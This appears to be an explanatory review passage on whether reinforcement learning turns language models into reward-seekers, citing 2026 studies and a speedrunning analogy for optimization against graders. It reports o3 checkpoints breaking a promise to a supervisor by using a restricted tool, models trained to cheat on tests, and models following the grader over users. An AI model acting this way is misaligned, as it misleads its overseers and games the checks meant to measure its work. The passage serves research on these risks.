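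Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, such as the one between Turner and Christiano.

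The variety of the training tasks may matter as well. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning starts out rare. Even when it was made rarer, it still came to dominate after training if the tasks were diverse enough. This may be because every task can reinforce reasoning about what the grader rewards, while a trick for one kind of task is reinforced only by that kind. The boundary between dominating and not dominating was nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting frequency required multiplying the diversity by about the same factor. A toy model can't show where real training lies relative to that boundary.

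### Whether real training produces reward-seekers

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly because, whenever the grader rewards helpfulness, a model aimed at pleasing its grader behaves identically to one aimed at helping its user.

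Their solution was to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes too:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. In one set, for example, the grader likes one style of code and users like another.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents.
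3. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

The swap is necessary because a model that learns only the grader's preferences may infer that users share them. When the grader and users disagree, the model has to follow one or the other.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

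| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the early version, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second. In the late version, they were nearly 70 times as high. The late version already broke its promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the second belief, that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model break its promise less often.

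The same trend appeared in 14 coding tests with harmless differences of style. The model increasingly followed the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership, while its preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had become more responsive to everything in the documents.

A shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes exploiting tests from seeking reward, a distinction that also applies to the older cases. A model can exploit its tests from a narrow habit, such as marking every difficult test to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. A model that does reason about reward may still behave well if it believes that good behaviour earns the reward. Whether a model exploits its tests is therefore not enough to establish whether it seeks reward.

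The two do seem connected, however. Redwood Research had separately trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the habit less thoroughly.

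These results support Christiano's prediction for one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project from December, describes an attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. But the effect did not appear. The two models were trained differently, so the failure does not refute the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

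Training can also produce an agent that pursues neither the task nor the reward. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent that learned to run to the right after being rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. Researchers still had no principled way to predict what agents would pursue in unfamiliar settings, so Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using more than 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 test environments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

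The o3 result still changes the argument about argmax. Turner and Baker advise designers not to build an agent that cares about its evaluations, but a local training method with no argmax search appears to have moved o3 in that direction. A late version of the model acted somewhat like the boy who cares only about his mother's judgement, and this could have happened without anyone at OpenAI choosing that design.

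That supports a narrower version of the opposing inference, namely that avoiding argmax search in the design does not guarantee that the trained agent will ignore its grader. It does not show that the agent will search for the worst errors in the grader's judgement. A model could break a promise because its grader seems to reward doing so, after considering only two options. The promise test was not designed to measure whether such a model would also look for unusual ways to fool its grader.

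Another objection to Turner and Baker applies even to agents that don't seek reward. A commenter on their essay pointed out that people don't search all plans, yet still reason themselves into cults and strange ideologies. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might encounter seductive errors just as often. Turner conceded the danger but expected a sensible agent to avoid thoughts likely to exploit its own judgement, whereas an agent that wants high grades would seek them out. The amount of thinking still matters, as the five-option example shows. An agent that compares five options a million times has evaluated five million options, and some of its choices will rest on large errors.

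### Speedrunning as a picture of optimization pressure

Jay Bailey, commenting on the same debate, suggested speedruns as a way to build intuition about strong optimization. One of Bailey's examples was a *Super Mario 64* run, programmed frame by frame, that presses the A button as rarely as possible. The other was a glitch that uses the console's hardware to make a second glitch more reliable. A community of clever players achieves things that no single person could, and Bailey took this as a rough picture of slightly superhuman ability.

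The comparison works best for Bailey's distinction between software that is free of bugs in normal use and software that is secure against someone trying to break it. Suppose a fault appears by accident once in a billion hours of play. If a million people play for 100 hours each, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that any of them will see it. But a player who knows the right sequence of buttons can trigger it every time. Likewise, testing a grader on ordinary answers gives false reassurance about how it will score answers that somebody has optimized against it.

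One reader objected that speedrunners rely on knowledge from outside the game, which an AI system inside the real world would not have. This is partly right, since the "credits warp" in *Super Mario World* depends on knowing how the console's memory is laid out, and nobody can read the source code of the physical world. But players used the backwards long jump before they understood it, and, as another reader noted, evolutionary and reinforcement learning methods find exploits from inside a game with no such knowledge. Many AI systems also work in places where the grader is a program on the same computer. The Autoresearch program read the future availability of cheap machines, much as a speedrunner might read a console's memory.

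Speedrunners also set out to find exploits, so they are much more like the agent Turner and Baker warn against than like GenProg. Other players know about the backwards long jump and never use it, because they enjoy climbing the stairs. But if a tournament admitted players on finishing time alone, nearly all its entrants would use the jump, including some who would rather climb.
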